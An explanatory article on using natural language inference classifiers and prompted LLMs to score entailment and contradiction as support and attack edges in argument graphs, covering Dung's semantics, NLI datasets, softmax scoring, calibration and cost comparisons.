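# Natural language inference models as scorers of entailment and contradiction in argument graphs, and their reliability

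## Entailment, contradiction and argument graphs

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. In an argument graph, each node is an argument in a dispute, and each edge is an arrow showing that one argument attacks or supports another. Fairly simple algorithms can use the graph to work out which arguments survive the attacks on them, or how strong each argument is.

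NLI comes from natural language processing, and argument graphs come from knowledge representation. Researchers combine them because argument graph algorithms take support and attack edges as input, and NLI judgements resemble those edges, with entailment similar to support and contradiction similar to attack. How similar they are depends on how the terms are defined, and the definitions are looser than the words suggest.

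### Entailment as a typical reader judges it

The usual definition of entailment comes from the 2005 PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge. Its organisers, Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, say in the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) that a premise entails a hypothesis if people reading the premise in the ordinary way would infer the hypothesis from it. The report on a later edition, *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, defines entailment as holding when a human reader would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The reader may use background knowledge. For example, a sentence about a visit to Peugeot's renovated car factory entails that Peugeot manufactures cars.

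Logicians use a stricter definition. A premise logically entails a hypothesis if every interpretation of the non-logical words that makes the premise true also makes the hypothesis true. Only logical words like "and", "not" and "every" keep fixed meanings. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes an intermediate notion, semantic entailment, in which all the words keep their meanings and the hypothesis must be true in every possible world where the premise is. "Tom is thin" semantically entails "Tom is not overweight" but does not logically entail it, because the inference depends on the meanings of "thin" and "overweight".

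Textual entailment is weaker than both. One PASCAL premise mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed Cardinal Posadas Ocampo, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. He could in theory have been wounded in the shootout and died the next year, but the annotators marked the pair as an entailment because their guidelines were to accept inferences that are very probable but not certain.

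*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* calls this kind of definition "entailment by democracy" and objects that it offers no standard for judging an inference correct. The objection seems right, and it matters in practice because a model trained on such labels learns to predict what annotators would say, and annotators can agree on a bad inference. Still, hardly any argument from a real debate would pass the strict test, so anyone who wants to apply NLI to debates has little choice but to use the loose one.

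The definitions also vary in strictness. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) describes how Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built the first very large NLI dataset, the Stanford corpus of about 570,000 pairs. They showed workers a photo caption and asked for one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) keeps "definitely" in its definitions of entailment and contradiction. But the language model acting as judge in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) has to decide only whether the hypothesis is "most likely true" or "most likely false". The cardinal pair is an entailment under the "most likely" wording and arguably neutral under the "definitely" wording.

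Entailment has a direction. In the Stanford corpus, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport", and all five annotators agreed. The reverse does not hold, because the men might be playing tennis. Two texts entail each other only when they mean the same thing, so the PASCAL organisers could treat a correct machine translation as one that both entails the reference translation and follows from it.

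*Entailed Between the Lines* separates explicit entailments, which follow from the words and grammar (a paraphrase, for example), from implied ones, which take an extra step of reasoning, world knowledge or conversational sense. The distinction matters for debates because people arguing tend to leave that extra step to the listener. By the paper's count, though, most NLI benchmarks contain a disproportionate share of explicit entailments.

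### Contradiction and neutral

On the strict definition, two texts contradict each other if there is no possible world in which both are true. In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) found this too strict to be useful and instead counted two texts as contradictory if they are extremely unlikely to be true together. By this definition, "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" contradict each other, although each could have sold the other a boat. De Marneffe and colleagues also mark a contradiction when two reports give conflicting accounts of an event, even if both sentences can be true as reports. An example is a pair in which one sentence says that eyewitnesses said a man jumped over a station turnstile, and the other says that leaked documents suggest he walked in casually.

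They add that the texts must concern the same event, so a sentence giving Pluto's moon a diameter of 25 miles does not contradict one giving Titan a diameter of 5,100 kilometres. This condition is hard to apply. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences about a sunken boat, one placing the sinking in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same boat, but are neutral if they describe different boats. An annotator who never assumes a shared event will find contradictions only between sweeping general statements, while one who always assumes it will have to say that "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today". Bowman and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by tying both sentences of a pair to one photographed scene, but posts in an online debate have no such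 scene to tie them together.

Neutral covers all remaining pairs, which are of several kinds. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) lists pairs on unrelated topics, pairs where something about the context blocks the inference, and pairs where the hypothesis is more specific than the premise. Annotators agree least on this label. In the Stanford corpus, their agreement measured by Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. For the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella", three of the five annotators chose neutral, which is the official label, while one chose entailment and one chose contradiction.

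### Attack and acceptance

The theory of argument graphs starts with Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), which defines an argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a relation that records which argument attacks which. In the graph, arguments are nodes and attacks are arrows. The theory uses only this structure and ignores the content of the arguments.

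An acceptance semantics is a rule that decides from the arrows which arguments to accept and which to reject. Dung's basic idea, in plain words, is to accept an argument when every one of its attackers is rejected, and to reject it when at least one attacker is accepted. An argument with no attackers is therefore accepted at once. His own example is a quarrel between representatives of two warring countries. The first blames the second's government for blocking negotiations, since it refuses to recognise his own. The second replies that the refusal is mutual. The first answers that the other government is a terrorist one. Nothing attacks this last argument, so it stands; it defeats the reply, and the opening accusation stands with it. (Dung sums up the principle with a saying about the one who has the last word.)

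Formally, a set of arguments $S$ defends an argument if $S$ attacks every attacker of that argument, and the argument is then acceptable with respect to $S$. $F(S)$ is the set of all arguments that are acceptable with respect to $S$. In a finite graph, applying $F$ repeatedly, starting from the empty set, eventually gives a set that no longer changes, which Dung calls the grounded extension. He also proves that if a graph contains no endless chain of attacks, which for a finite graph means no cycles, then his main semantics all give this same set.

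When attacks form a cycle, different rules for accepting arguments can give different results. For example, the argument that Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker and the argument that he was not a pacifist because he was a Republican attack each other. The grounded extension is empty, so neither argument is accepted. A more permissive rule, the preferred extension, takes the largest sets of arguments that can defend themselves. Here there are two such sets, each containing one of the arguments.

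Dung's framework has no arrow for agreement. A bipolar argumentation framework adds one: a second relation, support, alongside attack.

### The debate on mobile phones and driving

Cabrio and Villata (2012), in *Combining Textual Entailment and Argumentation Theory for Supporting Online Debates Interactions*, were early in joining the two halves. They took debates from Debatepedia, an online encyclopedia of arguments for and against contested proposals, had a textual entailment system label pairs of arguments, and fed the labels to Dung's rule as supports and attacks. Their worked example has four arguments:

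- **A1**: using a mobile phone while driving is a public hazard.
- **A2**: research shows that drivers on the phone react much more slowly in braking tests than other drivers, and do worse even than drivers who have been drinking.
- **A3**: regulation could cancel the safety benefits of a phone in the car, since a driver stuck in traffic who can call to say he will be late is less stressed and less inclined to drive aggressively.
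- **A4**: apologising by phone is little different from apologising at the office, so drivers should keep to the speed limit, arrive late and apologise then.

A2 entails A1, which gives a support. A3 contradicts A1 and A4 contradicts A3, which gives two attacks. The accepted arguments then follow in a few steps:

1. Nothing attacks A2 or A4, so both are accepted.
2. A4 attacks A3, and A4 is accepted, so A3 is rejected.
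3. The only attacker of A1 is A3, which is rejected, so A1 is accepted.

In Dung's notation, $F(\emptyset) = \{A2, A4\}$ and $F(\{A2, A4\}) = \{A1, A2, A4\}$. Applying $F$ again changes nothing, and because the graph has no cycles, this set is the only solution. Within this debate, the claim that the phone is a public hazard is therefore accepted.

A1 would still be accepted without A2, because in the simplest reading of support that Cabrio and Villata offer, a support does not affect acceptance. A strict annotator might well call A3 neutral towards A1 rather than contradictory, since a phone could be a hazard overall and still calm some drivers in traffic jams. But Cabrio and Villata took their reference labels from Debatepedia's columns, counting every "pro" as an entailment and every "con" as a contradiction.

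Cabrio and Villata returned to that assumption in a follow-up on the same debate topics, *Detecting Bipolar Semantic Relations among Natural Language Arguments with Textual Entailment*. They report that entailment is narrower than support and contradiction is narrower than attack. In about a third of 320 argument pairs, one argument supported or attacked the other without entailing or contradicting it. For example, someone who writes that chewing coca is bad for the health attacks the claim that it gives an energy boost, but both statements can be true.

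### What a support does

Leaving acceptance unchanged can have the awkward result that a text is accepted while something it entails is rejected. If nobody had posted A4, A3 would be accepted and A1 rejected, but A2, which entails A1, would stay accepted because nothing attacks it.

Theorists repair this by letting supports create further attacks. They disagree about which attacks to add because support has several interpretations, as *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026) notes. Under the deductive interpretation, accepting an argument requires accepting whatever it supports. Under the necessary interpretation, the supported argument can be accepted only if its supporter is also accepted. Cabrio and Villata compare four proposals.

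| Additional attack | If a supports b, and... | then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported | b attacks c | a attacks c |
| Secondary | c attacks a | c attacks b |
| Mediated | c attacks b | c attacks a |
| Extended | a attacks c | b attacks c |

The mediated attack belongs to the deductive reading, which fits entailment because if the hypothesis is false, something in the premise must be wrong too. In the phone debate, it adds an attack from A3 on A2. With A4 present, A3 is rejected anyway and the accepted set stays the same. Without A4, A2 is now rejected along with A1, which removes the awkward result of accepting A2 but not A1. However, the method also adds false attacks. When Cabrio and Villata added every mediated attack to their debates, they got 335 new pairs, and their annotators found no conflict between the two texts in 103 of them.

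### Base scores and strengths

For many purposes, a degree of acceptance is more useful than a choice between accepting and rejecting an argument. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) is a starting point for assigning such degrees. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) defines it as a quadruple $\langle X, A, S, \tau \rangle$, where $X$ is a finite set of arguments, $A$ is an attack relation, $S$ is a support relation that shares no pair with $A$, and $\tau$ is a function that gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) allows the base score to be any real number. The base score is an argument's strength before the rest of the graph is taken into account. Removing the base scores leaves a bipolar framework, and removing the support relation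 as well leaves Dung's framework.

A gradual semantics then computes each argument's final strength, starting from its base score. Supporters raise the strength and attackers lower it, each by an amount that depends on its own strength. Under such a rule, A2 now raises A1's strength. Many such rules exist, and they use different formulas and sometimes rank the same arguments differently.

A QBAF assigns numbers to its arguments, while its edges are either present or absent. An NLI model instead scores a pair of arguments, which corresponds to an edge. Whoever builds the graph therefore has to choose a cut-off above which a score becomes an edge, or use an extended graph with weighted edges.

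### From text to verdict

A complete system runs through these steps in order.

1. **Split the text into arguments.** Debatepedia did most of this for Cabrio and Villata, since each entry was already one argument. Raw text is harder, because speakers leave things out and refer back with pronouns. The PASCAL annotators replaced such references by hand so that each text could stand alone.
2. **Score pairs.** The model that does this is the edge scorer. It can be an NLI classifier, which learns from human-labelled pairs to return a probability for each of the three labels; a prompted LLM scorer, a general language model that reads the question in its instructions; or a classifier trained on argument data. Because direction matters, $n$ arguments give $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs. The test debate on phones had 11 arguments, hence 110 possible pairs, of which Cabrio and Villata scored 10: they compared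 each argument only with the main claim or with an earlier argument it answered.
3. **Build edges.** High entailment becomes support, and high contradiction becomes attack. Contradiction as de Marneffe and colleagues define it has no direction, so the direction of an attack must come from somewhere else. In the Debatepedia graphs it comes from the order of the discussion, with the newer argument attacking the older.
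4. **Compute acceptance or strengths.** Dung's rule gives a set of accepted arguments, a gradual semantics gives a number for each. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) is a recent design of the second sort, joining arguments mined by a language model to a QBAF.
5. **Use the result.** A debate platform can rank arguments by strength. An editor can look for inconsistency, for example an argument that both supports and attacks the same claim, and the graph will show where it lies. Or a developer can optimise: turn the score into a reward and train a language model to write text that earns more of it. Training then favours whatever the edge scorer rates highly, including any inference that it wrongly accepts.

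## How an NLI classifier is trained and what its scores mean

An NLI classifier learns to reproduce human labels, so the meaning of its scores depends on who wrote the training pairs, what instructions they had, and how the dataset's builders settled disagreements. For example, Laurer's public classifier *DeBERTa-v3-large-mnli-fever-anli-ling-wanli* was trained on the five datasets in its name: MultiNLI, FEVER, ANLI (whose writers tried to fool existing models), LingNLI and WANLI. Most of these follow a method that the Stanford corpus, SNLI, introduced in 2015.

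### Where the labels come from

For SNLI, workers were given a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it. For the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field", their instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as a neutral sentence and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction.

Bowman and colleagues then had four more people label about 57,000 of the 570,152 pairs. The official, or gold, label is the one that at least three of the five people chose, counting the writer. About 2% of the checked pairs had no such majority. The checked pairs include all 20,000 development and test pairs, but more than nine in ten of the 550,152 training pairs have only the label the writer intended. The majority overruled the writer in 6.8% of the checked pairs, and would probably overrule a similar share of the unchecked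 training labels.

Photo captions are short and concrete, with little about time, belief or obligation. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, kept the SNLI procedure but drew premises from ten genres, including fiction, government documents, telephone calls, travel guides and articles from the magazine Slate. The resulting corpus, MultiNLI, has about 433,000 pairs. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so developers can test a classifier on genres it was not trained on. Some pairs are fairly close to arguments. For the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy", the gold label is neutral, though one annotator chose entailment.

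The change of genre greatly affected the models of 2017. ESIM, a strong neural model at the time, had 86.7% accuracy on SNLI's test set when trained on SNLI, but 60.7% when trained on MultiNLI.

FEVER (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) began as a fact-checking dataset. Annotators wrote short claims from Wikipedia sentences and then altered them, for instance by negating them or swapping one entity for another. Annotators who had not seen the source sentence then marked each of the 185,445 claims as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or lacking enough information. The NLI version on Hugging Face, an online repository of models and datasets, maps these labels to entailment, contradiction and neutral, and uses the claim as the hypothesis. For the premise, *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used evidence from the automatic retrieval system described in *Combining Fact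 Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks* (2018). A copy on Hugging Face has 208,346 training pairs, more than there are claims, presumably because one claim can appear with several pieces of evidence.

FEVER's annotators had to assume less than SNLI's when judging what a text rules out. Given a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer, they were supposed to mark "Shakira is Canadian" as lacking enough information, since a person can hold two citizenships. An annotator following SNLI's instructions might well have marked the same pair as a contradiction. Training one classifier on both kinds of data therefore mixes two conventions about how much a reader may assume.

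WANLI reverses the division of labour: a language model writes the pairs and people label them. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, built it in four steps:

1. They trained a classifier on MultiNLI and picked out the quarter of the pairs on which its confidence in the correct label had fluctuated most during training.
2. They put each such pair into a prompt with four similar pairs carrying the same label, and had GPT-3 write new pairs in the same pattern. From a pair about a 5% chance that a part is free of defects, GPT-3 produced "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and "99 percent of the seats were occupied".
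3. They kept the half of the new pairs on which the classifier's probabilities varied most from one stage of its training to another.
4. Two workers labelled each remaining pair and could revise its wording.

The workers revised only 3.54% of the 107,885 pairs in the final dataset, so the text is almost entirely GPT-3's. When two workers chose different labels, Liu and colleagues picked one of the two at random. For example, one pair has the premise that violent crime "has dropped by almost half since 1991" and the hypothesis that it has not dropped by half. One worker labeled it entailment and the other contradiction, so the label was chosen at random. In an argument graph, that label would determine whether the premise supports or attacks the hypothesis.

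Even so, WANLI seems to be good training data. RoBERTa-large, then a widely used encoder, did better on all eight outside test sets when trained on WANLI than when trained on MultiNLI, which is four times the size. On a hand-curated diagnostic set, its accuracy was 72.7% with WANLI and 68.5% with MultiNLI.

| Dataset | Training pairs | Premise | Hypothesis | Source of the training label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
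| SNLI | 550,152 | Photo caption | Worker | Mostly the writer's intention |
| MultiNLI | 392,702 | Sentence from one of five genres | Worker | The writer's intention |
| FEVER-NLI | 208,346 | Wikipedia evidence | Annotator's claim | A second annotator's verdict on the claim |
| WANLI | 102,885 | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | Two workers, with a random choice if they differ |

### From a pair of texts to three probabilities

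The classifier takes the premise followed by the hypothesis as a single input, with one marker at the start and another between the two texts. An encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa, already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, turns each word or piece of a word into a vector. Each layer of the encoder updates every vector using all the others, so information from the premise can affect how the encoder represents the hypothesis. Swapping the two texts usually changes the scores, as it should, because one text can entail another without the reverse being true.

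The final vector at the start marker, $h$, serves as a summary of the whole pair. A last layer multiplies it by a matrix $W$ and adds a vector $b$, which gives three numbers called logits, one per label:

$$z = Wh + b$$

The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_E} + e^{z_N} + e^{z_C}}$$

Here $k$ is one of the labels $E$ (entailment), $N$ (neutral) and $C$ (contradiction). During training, the cross-entropy loss for a pair with label $y$ is

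$$L = -\log p_y$$

and the training algorithm adjusts $W$, $b$ and the encoder to lower the average loss over all pairs.

In an example from the phone debate, the premise is the argument that a call can calm a driver stuck in traffic, and the hypothesis is the claim that phones at the wheel are a public hazard. The logits, invented for illustration, are $-1.0$ for entailment, $1.5$ for neutral and $1.2$ for contradiction. Their exponentials are about 0.37, 4.48 and 3.32, which sum to 8.17. Dividing by the sum gives probabilities of 0.05, 0.55 and 0.41, which add up to 1 before rounding. If the pair's label is neutral, the loss is $-\log 0.55 \approx 0.60$. If the label is contradiction, as the argument's place in Debatepedia's "con" column would imply, the loss is about 0.90. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is $p_k - 1$ for the correct label and $p_k$ for the others.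 With neutral as the label, the derivatives are 0.05, $-0.45$ and 0.41, so a training step raises the neutral logit and lowers the other two.

The choice of loss also determines what the probabilities estimate. Suppose that annotators who label a pair choose the three labels with frequencies $q_E$, $q_N$ and $q_C$. The expected loss on the pair is then

$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k = H(q) + KL(q \,\|\, p)$$

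where $H(q)$, the entropy of the annotators' labels, does not depend on the classifier, and $KL(q \,\|\, p)$ is a measure of mismatch that is zero only when $p = q$. So the best possible output is the proportion of annotators who would choose each label. But a training pair normally comes with just one label. A large network can lower its loss on that pair by pushing the label's probability towards 1, even if half of all annotators would have chosen something else.

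These classifiers are usually tested on pairs that resemble their training pairs, and they do well on them. In 2019, Nie, Williams and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SNLI and MultiNLI and got 92.6% accuracy on SNLI and 90.8% on the MultiNLI genres that also appear in training. Individual annotators match the gold label 89.0% and 88.7% of the time on the two datasets, so the classifier was better than a single annotator at predicting the label most annotators would choose.

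### Turning three probabilities into one score

An edge needs one number, or a yes or no. There are three common ways to get it. A developer can use the entailment probability $p_E$ alone as a support score (with $p_C$ as a separate attack score), can take the difference $p_E - p_C$, which runs from $-1$ to 1, or can take the most probable label (the argmax) and draw an edge only if its probability reaches some threshold. These can disagree about which pairs have the stronger support, as three invented pairs show:

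| Pair | $p_E$ | $p_N$ | $p_C$ | $p_E - p_C$ | Argmax, threshold 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.15 | Support |
| Y | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.46 | No edge |
| Z | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.22 | Support |

Ranking by entailment probability gives the order X, Y, Z, while ranking by the difference gives Y, Z, X. The argmax rule gives support edges to X and Z but not to Y, even though Y ranks above Z on both measures. Raising the threshold to 0.5 also removes Z's edge.

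I would be most wary of the difference between the entailment and contradiction probabilities, because it gives the same score to two different situations. A pair with half its probability on entailment and half on contradiction scores 0, and so does a pair that is certainly neutral. The first might be like the "almost half" pair, where the texts are clearly related and the dispute is over whether one entails or contradicts the other. The second may be two unrelated remarks. A developer who wants to tell these apart has to keep all three probabilities.

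### When annotators disagree

If the probabilities estimate how annotators would vote, one can check them against the judgments of many annotators. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), took 100 pairs from each of five datasets and asked 50 people to rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

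They tested whether disagreement was just noise around one true answer. For each pair, they fitted two statistical models to most of the ratings, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several, and compared them on ten ratings they had held back. A single curve was enough for most pairs. But in 20% of the pairs, a second curve with more than a fifth of the weight captured a group of raters clustered around a different answer, and in general the extra curves also fitted the held-back ratings better. These raters seem to have read the sentences differently, for example over whether "swatting" something necessarily means hitting it with force.

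Raters disagreed more when they had more context. The variance of their ratings was 0.34 when they judged two single words, 0.41 with whole sentences, and 0.56 with a paragraph as premise. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat this as exploratory, since longer texts are also more tiring to rate, but it gives reason to doubt that full arguments will get more consistent labels than captions.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, kept the usual three labels and collected 100 annotations per pair. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 1,514 SNLI pairs and 1,599 MultiNLI pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The new majority label differed from the old one in 25% of these SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. In one pair, the premise is that a woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones,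 and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral. The changes amount to only 4% and 5% of the full development sets, because the selection favoured contested pairs. Carelessness probably doesn't explain them, since an entry test of easy pairs screened out about 40% of would-be annotators and hidden test questions removed others later.

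Both studies then compared the human votes with classifiers' softmax outputs. Nie, Zhou and Bansal measured the gap with the Jensen-Shannon distance,

$$JSD(p, q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} KL(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} KL(q \,\|\, m)}, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

which is 0 for identical distributions. A second group of 100 people came within 0.06 of the first group on the SNLI pairs and 0.07 on the MultiNLI pairs. The best classifier on the SNLI pairs managed 0.22. On the MultiNLI pairs every classifier scored between 0.305 and 0.317, slightly worse than the 0.302 you get by giving each label one third without reading the texts. The larger versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa were more accurate there than the smaller ones but further from the human distribution. Accuracy also depended heavily on agreement, falling from about 90% on the pairs with the most agreement to about 50% on those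 with the least.

Even on pairs where BERT picked the majority label, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found a cross-entropy of 0.37 between its probabilities and the human ones, against the 0.03 they would expect from chance variation. They noticed that the classifier's probabilities mostly reflected the dataset. A BERT classifier trained on SNLI put nearly all its probability on one label, while one trained on PASCAL data nearly always spread it over several, whatever people thought of the pair.

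### Why the probability is not a degree of support

Even a classifier that predicted the annotators' votes perfectly would not measure how strongly one argument supports another. Braking tests in which drivers on the phone react slowly are good evidence that phones are a hazard, but they do not make it *definitely* true. An annotator following SNLI's instructions could reasonably choose neutral, which would give this evidence a low entailment score. "Phones at the wheel are a public danger" would get a higher score as a premise for "phones at the wheel are a public hazard" because it restates the claim, even though it adds no reason to believe it.

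A split vote is also ambiguous. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) points out that a distribution over labels can come from one uncertain inference that everyone shares or from several definite ones. An entailment probability of 0.6 might mean something like partial support, where the hypothesis is somewhat likely given the premise. It might instead mean that 60% of readers find the hypothesis certain and 40% find that it does not follow at all, because the two groups understood a word differently.

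Some of the variation comes from annotators' habits. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) describes how some annotators accept a hypothesis that adds a small, plausible detail, while others apply a stricter standard and reject it. It is hard to predict from a pair whether annotators will accept the addition. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, 97 of 100 annotators accepted an added "said the report" in one pair, but only 7 accepted an added "all year round" in another. A classifier trained on these labels will assign very different scores to additions that look equally small.

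### Calibration and temperature scaling

A weaker requirement is that the classifier be right as often as its probabilities imply. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives its chosen label a probability of 0.8, that label is correct 80% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, the probability of the chosen label, and computes

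$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| acc(B_m) - conf(B_m) \right|$$

where $acc$ is the share of correct predictions in the bin and $conf$ is the average confidence. If 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 but an accuracy of 0.85, and the other 40 have 0.60 for both, the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.06$.

A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. For example, one that always gives each label a probability of one third has an ECE of zero on a test set with equal numbers of each label.

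Temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues popularised in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on labelled pairs held back from training. Overconfident classifiers get a $T$ above 1, which pulls their probabilities towards one third. This can correct general overconfidence, and it takes little computation because it adds only one number to the model.

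Temperature scaling cannot change which label is most probable for a pair, so accuracy stays the same. It also cannot correct errors that differ from pair to pair. If a classifier is overconfident where readers are split and underconfident where they agree, raising $T$ reduces the first error and worsens the second.

Temperature scaling can change the order of pairs. Suppose one pair has probabilities of 0.54, 0.23 and 0.23 for entailment, neutral and contradiction, and another has 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. With $T = 2$, the first pair's entailment probability drops to 0.43 and the second's to 0.47, so the second pair now has the higher support score. The developer also needs to reset any threshold chosen before scaling.

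Label frequencies also differ between training data and debates, which is probably a bigger problem for argument graphs. SNLI's and MultiNLI's procedures produce the three labels in equal numbers, while WANLI has only about 15% contradictions because GPT-3 was bad at imitating them. In a debate, most of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of arguments have little to do with each other. If pairs with a given label look the same in both settings, one can correct the scores by multiplying each probability by the label's frequency in the debate, dividing by its frequency in training, and rescaling so that the three sum to 1.

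Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of entailment, neutral and contradiction pairs gives a pair 0.60 for entailment, 0.30 for neutral and 0.10 for contradiction. In a debate where 90% of pairs are neutral and 5% carry each of the other labels, correcting for these frequencies lowers the entailment probability to about 0.10, so an entailment edge between the two statements is probably spurious. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it never changes which label is most probable, and here that label changes from entailment to neutral.

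### Classifiers compared with prompted LLMs

A prompted LLM scorer needs no training specifically for this task. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) tested prompted LLMs as replacements for the original predictors on the test sets of 24 computational linguistics papers. The prompt alone was good enough on about a quarter of the test sets, mostly those that call for a single judgement with plain labels. Where it fell short, the most common reason was that the label's name left out a convention the annotators had followed. NLI labels rely on several such conventions (whether two texts describe the same event, how sure "definitely" is), so I expect a prompt that only names the three labels to have the same problem.

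With 500 labelled examples, calibration and a search for better-worded questions closed most of the gap, doing about as well as a small fine-tuned encoder. Fine-tuning an open LLM on the same examples was the most accurate option and closed nearly all of the gap.

The clearest advantage of small encoders is their lower cost. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared three fine-tuned encoders with prompted LLMs, including GPT-4o, on sentiment and topic tasks. On long film reviews, the LLMs were more accurate, at 96.1% to 96.5% against 94.8% for the best encoder, but a million requests cost \$843 to \$2,120 with the LLMs and \$12 to \$33 with the encoders. On single-sentence reviews, a million requests cost \$192 to \$600 with the LLMs and \$5 to \$8 with the encoders. A graph of 1,000 arguments has 999,000 ordered pairs, so these are roughly the prices of scoring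 every pair in one such graph, with long or short arguments. Models newer than GPT-4o will have changed both the accuracies and the prices, but LLMs would have to become roughly 25 times cheaper or more to match the encoders' prices.

The calibration of a prompted scorer depends heavily on the prompt. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) asked LLMs whether one variable directly causes another, which is also a way of scoring edges, though not NLI. For one small model on one dataset, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's stated confidence was 0.525 with a prompt that gave only the variables' names and 0.036 with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. With the second prompt, the confidence was close to the right level on average but useless for ranking, since its AUROC, a measure of how well scores separate two classes, was 0.44, and random ordering gives 0.5.

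To limit costs, one can score every pair with a classifier and send only the uncertain ones to an LLM. This saves money only if the classifier is uncertain about the pairs that need the LLM, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's results give some reason to doubt that it is.

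## Turning pair scores into support and attack edges

The usual rule turns entailment into support edges and contradiction into attack edges. In the debates on which Cabrio and Villata tested it, the rule would recover only about two thirds of the edges, even if every label were correct. A better classifier can't fix that, so how the graph's builder handles the remaining pairs matters a good deal.

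### Supports without entailment, attacks without contradiction

For their 2013 test, Cabrio and Villata took 19 debates from Debatepedia. They turned each debate's title into a statement, treated each user's opinion as one argument, and paired it with the title or with an earlier opinion it answered. This gave 310 arguments and 320 pairs, each already known to be a support or an attack. An annotator trained in linguistics then marked each pair as an entailment, a contradiction or neither.

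| Relation in the debate | Pairs | Entailment or contradiction | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support | 180 | 111 entailments (61.6%) | 69 |
| Attack | 140 | 100 contradictions (71.4%) | 40 |

A second annotator independently labelled 100 of the pairs, and the two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 before resolving their disagreements. The samples are small, so each percentage has a sampling error of about seven points either way, and it isn't clear that attacks fit the rule better than supports do.

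In the debate on whether coca is a narcotic, one opinion reports that a World Health Organization committee wanted the coca leaf to stay on the list of narcotics because cocaine is easy to extract from it. The annotators counted this as entailing the title, "Coca can be classified as a narcotic". Another opinion is that coca is not cocaine, has very mild effects when chewed, and should not be considered a narcotic, which contradicts the title.

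That second opinion also supports a third, that natural coca is not a narcotic and that it is absurd for a 1961 convention to treat it as one. Here the annotators found no entailment, presumably because the supporting text doesn't mention the convention. To entail a hypothesis, a premise has to establish everything in it, while a supporting text only has to make some of it more credible. Long posts that make several claims should therefore be easier to support than to entail.

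One text can also attack another without contradicting it. In the pair about coca's health risks and its energy boost, the first opinion attacks the second because it undermines the second's intended case for chewing coca. *A natural language bipolar argumentation approach to support users in online debate* has a similar pair about a right to internet access. One text calls access essential and says it must be a right. The other objects that such a right would stop parents from setting limits for their children. The pair's label is "unknown", the PASCAL name for neutral, even though the second text is an objection to the first.

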